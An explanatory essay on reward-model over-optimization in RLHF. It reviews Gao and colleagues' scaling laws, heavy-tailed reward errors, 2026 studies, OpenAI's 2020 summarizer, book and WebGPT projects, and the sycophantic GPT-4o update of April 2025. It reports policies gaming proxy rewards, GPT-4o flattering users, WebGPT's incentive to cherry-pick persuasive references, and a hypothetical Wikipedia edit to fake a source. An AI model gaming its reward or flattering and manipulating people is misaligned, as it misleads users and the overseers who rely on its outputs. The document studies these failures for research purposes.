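Larger reward models could be optimized further before quality fell. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

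More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training a model on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once barely changed its prediction loss (0.684 versus 0.686, where random guessing gives 0.693), but training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

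Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner, even though it was more capable. This is weak evidence, since only two sizes were compared.

The result for the KL penalty casts the most doubt on the 2019 design. Ziegler and colleagues had added the penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were reliable. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At the same divergence, a penalized policy got a higher score from the small reward model, but its gold score was no better. The penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, as ending the run sooner would also do. Gao and colleagues warned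 that this might depend on their training settings, and PPO itself limits how fast a policy changes. They left the penalty out of all their other runs.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so collecting new labels during the run should help. If researchers split a run into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, and α and β stay the same, the formula gives an extra gain of β d log k. In the invented example, splitting a 16-nat run in two adds 1.39 to a gain of 1.23. That increase looks implausibly large, and Gao and colleagues expected the rule to fail for very short stages, but they did not test it.

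### What the gold model cannot show

Gao and colleagues measured how far a small reward model departs from a larger "gold" model. They pointed out that this leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. If labelers like padding, the gold model will score it highly too, so its score will not fall when the policy starts to pad.

One of their examples shows a related problem, in which the gold model, the experiment's own measure of quality, scored a heavily optimized wrong answer above the right one. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and a reward model with 12 million parameters picked the best of N answers. It picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, a tornado from 100 and a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the pothole at 0.55.

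*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's choices, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, has the form of the best-of-N formula and fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the rise and fall seems better established than the exact equation.

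### The 2020 summarizer, rebuilt

In 2024, researchers from Hugging Face and elsewhere rebuilt the 2020 summarization project using Pythia, a family of open models. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size, and used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written references. Larger models did better, and GPT-3.5 chose the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model over the references nearly 80% of the time.

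Two runs of the smallest model over-optimized, though the researchers weren't looking for this. These policies ended at about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. One policy had stopped putting spaces between words and wrote text such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

The training had worked, in that both runs earned a higher total reward than the others even after the KL penalty. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 points at 50 nats and more than 4 points at 85, so the reward model must have been scoring the unspaced text very highly. All the models trained with the same β, which was evidently strong enough for the larger ones but too weak for some runs of the smallest.

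The GPT-3.5 figures for the smallest model need some care because its reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 might therefore have disliked the model's summaries even without over-optimization. But a summary without spaces is clearly bad, whatever GPT-3.5 prefers.

### Does a KL penalty protect against bad rewards?

Gao and colleagues found the penalty no better than stopping early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that the penalty can fail even when the policy has barely changed. It treats the reward as true quality plus an error and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

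Suppose that, for any large t, one in t³ of the starting model's outputs gets a reward more than t points too high. One output in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such outputs once in every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least one point, while its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead writes outputs overrated by more than a million points, once in every million attempts, its average reward rises by at least as much and the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. Almost all its outputs are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes.

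With a light tail, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If one output in eᵗ gets an error larger than t, a gain of one point requires about 1 nat, however extreme the outputs are.

The previous section's argument that errors unrelated to quality cannot make quality fall also depends on how heavy the errors' tails are. It multiplies probabilities by exp(e/β), and the average of this factor is infinite when the error e is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. If the errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with an enormous reward and no more quality than the starting model.

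They also doubted that holding the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in the style tasks, would help. A policy whose reward already comes mostly from rare, greatly overrated outputs can stay at the target while making those outputs more extreme and the rest worse.

There are several good replies, some from the paper itself. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found tails that looked light. The scores of 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 were close to a normal distribution, though results for random strings of tokens were less clear. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained about 0.03 in reward while diverging by 13.35 nats, nearly as far as OpenAI's final 2020 summarizers. They had not searched every possible text, and they thought future rewards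 might have heavier tails. A trading agent rewarded with its profits already has a heavy-tailed reward, since financial returns are heavy-tailed.

The proof also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that many other kinds of policy also get a high reward, and that ordinary training would more likely raise the reward and the divergence together. Training would also have to find the overrated outputs before it could favor them. The 2020 policies generated about a million summaries in training, so they would probably never have sampled a one-in-a-billion output unless training had first shifted them toward less extreme outputs of the same kind.

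The best reason to doubt that heavy tails caused the observed declines is that quality fell further than the theory predicts. In the basic version, quality returns to the level of the starting model, but the 2020 summaries and the unspaced ones from 2024 were far worse than that. Kwa and colleagues suggested that errors in real reward models depend on quality, so that whatever earns a large undeserved score also tends to make the text bad. Even a little dependence can do harm. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large for mediocre outputs and zero for very good and very bad ones. Strong selection then favors mediocre outputs with errors that happen to raise their scores, and the whole gain disappears, even with light tails.

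The penalty can therefore keep a policy from going too far if someone knows where the limit is. Gao and colleagues' result gives no reason to think that it also improves the policy's text before that point.

### Measurements from 2026

How far is too far depends on the reward model's training data, and two MIT researchers and a colleague there tried to work out how. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain that any policy can make:

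gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among the starting model's outputs, and p is the chance that a given output is relevant to a given prompt. Quality in this model follows a bell curve, with light tails. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot improve quality, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better outputs. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7 nats.

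The researchers also tested how the amount of training data affected the results. A gold model of 70 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers to chat prompts, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached as N increased.

The best gain grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two curves, but tests on the larger models without label noise favored the square root. When the researchers randomly flipped a third of the labels, the fit was slightly worse, at about 95% to 96%.

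Aouad and colleagues account for data more cleanly than Gao and colleagues did, but they cover only part of the curve. Best-of-8,192 sampling amounts to about 8 nats of KL divergence, and they trained no policies and used no human labels. Their formula sets an upper limit on gains and does not describe how badly a policy does after the peak.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied actual training in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, with a language model choosing the better of two stories at each step. Some of these judges answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. For the gold judge, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit users' votes for stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

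At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered straight away. Yet in one run with a reasoning judge, where judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy reached a gold rating of 803 and then dropped to 501 by step 460. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale the policy at its peak would beat its later self about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an untrained judge of the same kind was rated 542 at that step, so by then the training that had made the judge more accurate had made it worse for training a policy. The judges that answered straight away produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

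This goes against Gao and colleagues' tentative finding that two reward models with the same loss on test comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization. But Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge also answers straight away, which might favor judges of its own kind. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 is still a clear case of over-optimization, at least by the gold judge's measure.

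### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released product is harder to match to this pattern. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains ChatGPT on a mix of reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, along with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's first post,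 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user trial.

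As in 2020, OpenAI trained a policy on a stand-in for quality, and the policy did well on the stand-in while getting worse in ways that mattered. According to the commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who worked on the 2020 summarization paper and has since left OpenAI, called using thumbs-up data at all "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

But OpenAI changed the mix of rewards, and it did not report pushing the policy too hard against a fixed reward. It also published no reward scores, KL divergences or quality curve. Even light training on the new mix might have made the model more sycophantic, so the update provides little evidence about whether quality rises and then falls as optimization increases.

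The fault also seems to lie in a different part of the training loop than in 2020, when the reward model overrated summaries that labelers could see were bad. In 2025, many of the users giving feedback probably did like the flattering answers, so even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have rewarded flattery. This is closer to what happened in 2019, when labelers picked copied sentences, and Gao and colleagues' gold model leaves out this kind of error. It also helps explain why the user trial didn't catch the problem, since the trial measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up button.

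## What lessons were drawn at the time, and were they applied?

OpenAI's researchers had written about misleading ratings and over-optimized rewards years before the GPT-4o update, but neither the 2019 nor the 2020 paper uses the phrase "reward hacking" in its main text. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their summarizer "may be exploiting the fact that labelers rely on simple heuristics", and Stiennon and colleagues wrote of over-optimization. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked on both papers, had already used the term "reward hacking" in print in 2016.

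The researchers also treated the copying, the explicit text and the bad summaries of 2020 as separate problems with separate remedies. Two OpenAI projects from 2021 show which remedies the company used. Wu and colleagues built a book summarizer, and in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found.

### What the researchers concluded in 2019

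The researchers discussed online data collection at the greatest length. Because labeling, reward model training and policy training ran at the same time, a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Bugs were also hard to find, and the researchers often had to switch to offline mode, for example by training a reward model by itself, and then switch back until the next fault appeared. Bad labels were hard to catch in time.

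Ziegler and colleagues therefore planned to label outputs in batches between training runs, and OpenAI did so in 2020 and in both of its 2021 projects. However, Wu and colleagues asked whether training the reward model online might give better results.

Collecting labels in batches also lets researchers choose the outputs most useful for training the reward model, such as those whose scores are least certain. The 2019 paper recommended this technique, called active learning, but OpenAI seems not to have used it. Neither 2021 paper describes trying it, and Nakano and colleagues wrote that they had sampled answers for labeling "in an ad-hoc manner".

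The 2019 team had also hoped to train the reward model and the policy as one network with two outputs. Training the policy might then have strengthened the reward model and made its mistakes harder to exploit, and processing each text only once would have saved computation. Several attempts failed because there were at most 60,000 human choices to train on, against 2 million policy outputs. If the network saw each choice only once, the policy updates would swamp what it had learned about labelers, but repeating the choices to make up for this would lead it to memorize them.

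OpenAI kept the reward model and the policy separate from then on. In 2020 it also separated the policy from the value network, which PPO uses to predict how much reward an output will earn. Otherwise, early updates to the value network could have damaged the policy's pretrained language skills.

### Asking what is wrong with an output

Labelers asked to pick the best of four summaries can honestly disagree when each has a different fault, such as when one leaves out the main point and another contains an error. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two labelers who disagreed about which fault was worst might still agree that each had named a real one, which would make careless workers easier to find.

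OpenAI kept training its reward models on comparisons, but both 2021 teams also collected this kind of detail. Wu and colleagues had labelers highlight inaccurate or incoherent parts of summaries, and trained a model on these highlights before turning it into a reward model. The extra training did not help, although they called the experiment very exploratory.

For WebGPT, labelers marked each claim in an answer for how well its sources supported it and whether it was relevant. The researchers trained the reward model to predict some of this information along with the labeler's final choice, but its accuracy on final choices hardly improved. In the end they trained only on the final choice and ignored the difference between "better" and "much better".

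These results do not quite settle whether the 2019 suggestion was good, because both teams judged the extra detail by how well the reward model then predicted comparisons. If a labeler's choice rests on a shortcut, a reward model that gives real errors more weight than the labeler did will look less accurate on this measure.

### Judges from the same pool

Ziegler and colleagues also warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with labelers from the company that trained it. Good results show that the model satisfies those labelers, but not that the labelers are judging what the researchers care about.

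The WebGPT team applied this lesson in one of its evaluations, which compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The team hired new contractors for the comparison, gave them much shorter instructions and removed the citations from the model's answers. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time.

But the team gave more weight to another comparison, in which labelers preferred the model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser. The labelers in this comparison followed the procedure that had produced the training data. Nakano and colleagues gave sensible reasons for trusting it more, mainly that labelers cannot easily check facts without references. The 2019 warning still applies to it, particularly since five contractors had supplied about half of the project's data.

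### Was data quality the limiting factor?

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments and that online data collection had lowered it. OpenAI acted on this lesson more thoroughly than on any other in the paper, first by reforming its labeling in 2020 and then by employing many of the same labelers for the book project.

The evidence for the claim is weaker than OpenAI's response to it suggests. The better labels used in 2020 did not reliably reduce copying, and none of these papers reports training one reward model on careful labels and another on hurried ones. The researchers varied the number of labels instead. In 2020, doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by less. For WebGPT, doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by 1.8 points and doubling the size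 by only 0.4, so the two projects' results conflict even on whether data or size matters more.

Safety researchers outside OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the 2020 paper, concluding that data quality becomes very important and that even a very large model's reward cannot be optimized without limit.

### Mistakes that are easy to spot

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that when a summarizer makes up a fact, the mistake is fairly harmless and easy to spot by checking the original. But they expected more powerful systems with more important jobs to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

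Labelers may have taken shortcuts in 2019, which gives some reason to doubt that such mistakes are easy to spot in practice. Labelers can miss even an obvious mistake if finding it takes longer than guessing.

The prediction about subtler mistakes held up fifteen months later, when Nakano and colleagues decided not to measure directly how often WebGPT invented plausible details, because labelers found subtle inventions hard to notice.

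The 2020 paper proposed training models to help people evaluate other models' work. It also argued that where people disagree about what good behavior is, researchers' own labels probably should not be the standard, and that developers should hire labelers from the groups the technology affects.

OpenAI did not follow this recommendation for WebGPT, although people disagree about which sources are trustworthy. The researchers made those decisions themselves, expected that not everyone would agree with them, and checked how often labelers agreed with researchers (74% of the time). Most of the contractors had university degrees. When the team asked the model 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America, and only four focused on another named culture. The researchers listed the contractors' viewpoints and their own among the possible causes, along with the training text and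 the search results.

### Summarizing books a piece at a time

The book project put the idea of models helping people evaluate into practice. Labelers needed more than 12 hours to read a book and about another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as they needed for one small piece of the work. Wu and colleagues therefore split the job:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, some 200 for an average book. The model summarizes each in up to 128 tokens, and it also receives the summaries of earlier passages.
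2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
3. The model then summarizes those summaries in groups of up to eight, and the process repeats until only one summary is left.

At each level, labelers compared summaries of a fairly short text. Reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, and each comparison took about one and a half. Labelers didn't need to know the book, because models trained on the lower levels had already condensed it.

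This kind of help can hide mistakes. Labelers had instructions to judge a summary only against the text directly beneath it. If a summary at the bottom was wrong, a faithful summary one level up would repeat the mistake, and a labeler following the instructions should have approved that higher summary.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model summarized the passage as a marriage proposal. Labelers who had only the passage could easily have made the same mistake.

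The researchers had thought of a better arrangement, in which labelers would judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original when something seemed wrong. They decided against it because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and because it would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

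For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, which provided an independent check on the training labels that came from fragments. They gave a score of 6 out of 7 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than human-written ones.

### Two problems left over from 2020

In 2020, labelers preferred longer summaries and the models learned to write them. Wu and colleagues told labelers to choose the summary that made better use of its own length. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings, and the models did not often reach their length limit. The new instruction apparently removed a bias that the 2020 reward models still had after retraining, although the task had also changed.

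The 2020 team also lacked the labeling time to test whether well-written example summaries would have worked as well as comparisons. Wu and colleagues ran this test on single passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as training on 10,000 examples, but 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 examples. Labelers took about a third as long to make a comparison as to write an example, so comparisons seem to be the better use of people's time once a model writes fairly well.

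### Why did training on the whole tree help so little?

The researchers call the arrangement of passages and summaries a tree, and they trained the model on it from the bottom up. They began with the opening passages of each book, then added the summary that combines those passages, and finally moved on to the whole tree.

Extending training to the whole tree added little. Readers of the full books rated the model's summaries about as highly without this step. On BookSum, a public test of book summaries, the model without it scored slightly higher on ROUGE and slightly lower on another automatic measure. Further training on the whole tree then made the 175-billion-parameter model noticeably worse than the previous version. The team reported the drop and used the earlier version for its other results.

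Wu and colleagues offered several explanations. They had tuned the largest models very little because of the cost. The labels for upper levels may have been noisy, since labelers agreed with one another less when working from incoherent summaries.

The researchers also considered whether the mix of training tasks had caused the drop. In an average book, about nine in ten tasks are at the lowest level, but only about a third were in this stage of training. A model could have become worse on passages while improving on higher-level tasks, and the best whole-tree model did show this pattern. But the last model was worse at every level, so the researchers doubted that the mix was the cause.

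Over-optimization is also possible. The researchers first suspected the reward model or the supervised model, but neither had become less accurate on the lower levels. They noted that the reward model might still generalize worse once a policy was training against it, though they thought the main problem lay elsewhere. They also could not rule out a bug or chance.

A curve like the one from 2020, with labelers rating policies at several KL divergences, could have tested this explanation, but Wu and colleagues did not report one. They chose the strength of the KL penalty mostly by aiming for a divergence that seemed reasonable to them.

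OpenAI's researchers considered starting each round of training from the previous round's policy and measuring the KL penalty from that policy too. But reinforcement learning made the outputs less varied, and at one point their model strongly favored summaries that began with "[X] reflects". From then on, they started every round from the latest supervised model. This makes sense because a penalty measured from the previous policy ignores all earlier drift. The repeated opening also resembles, in a milder form, the template that the heavily optimized policy of 2020 produced.

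### Why did best-of-N beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT?

The WebGPT team first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations in which people answered questions using a simple text browser. Labelers then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, and the team trained reward models on roughly 16,000 of these. It used the reward models to train a policy with PPO and to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers from the imitation model.

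For the largest model, labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's ordinary ones 68% of the time, and the PPO policy's answers only 58% of the time. Those rates correspond to gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale. By the earlier best-of-N formula, choosing among 64 answers moves the policy by at most about 3.2 nats, while the PPO run stopped at around 12. So best-of-64 gained more than twice as much while moving the policy about a quarter as far.

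Nakano and colleagues gave some possible reasons why best-of-64 sampling did better than PPO. Browsing is unpredictable, and with 64 attempts the system can visit many more pages and judge afterwards which were useful. PPO also needs careful tuning, which best-of-64 does not. Neither of these reasons implies a fault in the reward model.

The paper suggested that the reward model may have been easier to over-optimize with PPO than with best-of-N, because it had learned mainly from answers produced by the imitation model and best-of-N. It added that the reward model "can easily be overoptimized", which might be why combining the two methods brought little benefit. PPO also makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-N less to choose from.

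The researchers did not test these explanations separately. They could have done so by labeling answers from the PPO policy, retraining the reward model and running PPO again, the cycle the 2019 paper had recommended.

The team trained a second reward model on held-out comparisons and used its scores to predict labelers' choices. They found that it predicted well where no reinforcement learning had taken place but made no such claim for PPO policies, which supports the suspicion of over-optimization. If its predictions did fail there, the PPO policy had probably found answers that both reward models overrated. Two members of the team, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, used the same idea of checking one reward model with another in their 2022 work with Leo Gao, where the second model was called the gold model.

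The warning from 2020 clearly influenced how the team ran PPO. The team stopped the runs at between 7 and 12 nats and had labelers compare a couple of limits for the largest model. These values are close to the 10 nats at which quality had peaked in 2020, although an episode of browsing is hard to compare with a 48-token summary. OpenAI then left reinforcement learning out of the main WebGPT models. That approach requires generating 64 answers to each question, and the team found PPO useful when less computing power was available for answering.

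### Citing sources to persuade

Labelers judged WebGPT answers by whether the claims were supported by a reliable reference or common knowledge, without having to research whether they were true. This made their work easier and their judgments more consistent, but support was a proxy for truth, as copying had been for accuracy in 2019.

Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references don't reflect the evidence fairly. They thought this would get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. They suggested remedies such as debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides.

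The WebGPT researchers reported early signs of the problem, chiefly that the model usually accepted the assumptions behind a question. To test this, they wrote skeptical, neutral and affirming versions of questions on about twenty conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. One of the affirming questions was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?"

Questions that affirmed a false belief seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the model endorsed the belief, and larger models rejected false beliefs more often. The experiment did not compare the imitation model with the optimized one, so it cannot show whether training on labelers' choices caused the effect. The incentives give reason for the worry, but the paper offers only weak evidence that it had come true.

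The 2020 paper had also mentioned persuasion, but as a form of misuse, in which a malicious developer trains a model to manipulate people's beliefs. In 2021 the concern was that well-meant training could push a model toward such manipulation.

The team also considered that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. The demonstrators would not have taught it to do this, but reinforcement learning would probably have rewarded it if the model had ever stumbled on it. WebGPT could not do this because it could only send searches and follow links. To prevent copying, the team also removed results from Reddit and Quora and hid pages that shared ten words in a row with the question or the reference answer.

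Labelers' shortcuts had been the problem in 2019. Nakano and colleagues surveyed their contractors three times during the project, and each time they asked whether the contractors had found quicker ways to do the task and what these were. The paper reports the contractors' ratings of pay and enjoyment but not their answers to this question.

For most of the project, labelers could skip every step except the final choice in 90% of comparisons, so they often didn't have to mark individual claims. The team later made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory. OpenAI paid labelers by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush, and a comparison took about ten minutes on average.

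### Which lessons lasted?

Starting reinforcement learning from a supervised model probably did more than any other change to reduce copying. It never appeared on a list of lessons, but every later project in this series did it. WebGPT did so for a reason unrelated to copying, since GPT-3 first had to learn the browser's commands from people's demonstrations.

Neither 2021 paper mentions the idea of an Andon cord for labelers, which seems to have been dropped. The closest suggestion is the WebGPT paper's remark that tripwire tests could help catch exploitative behavior early as models become more capable. Nobody wrote down the simpler safeguard of checking the reward's sign before a run.

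OpenAI's researchers remembered that a policy can be optimized too far against a reward model, but for some time they did little to measure when that happens. Both 2021 teams set a limit on KL divergence by judgment or from a few human comparisons, and neither published a new curve showing where further optimization starts to reduce quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022.

Paul Christiano worked on the 2019, 2020 and book projects, and the WebGPT team thanked him for helping to suggest its project. In January 2023 he defended this line of research in a post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He gave his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback between 2017 and 2020, and wrote that he still stood by them. He started from the view that the simplest plausible ways to align AI systems involve people. He also discussed arguments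 that the research had done more harm than good overall, and did not find them persuasive.

But he did not think such research was automatically good. He thought alignment research should address real alignment problems, and that nobody should assume progress with this training method is progress on alignment. By that standard, the 2020 experiment that deliberately made summaries worse was at least as valuable as the one that produced summaries labelers preferred to human-written ones.
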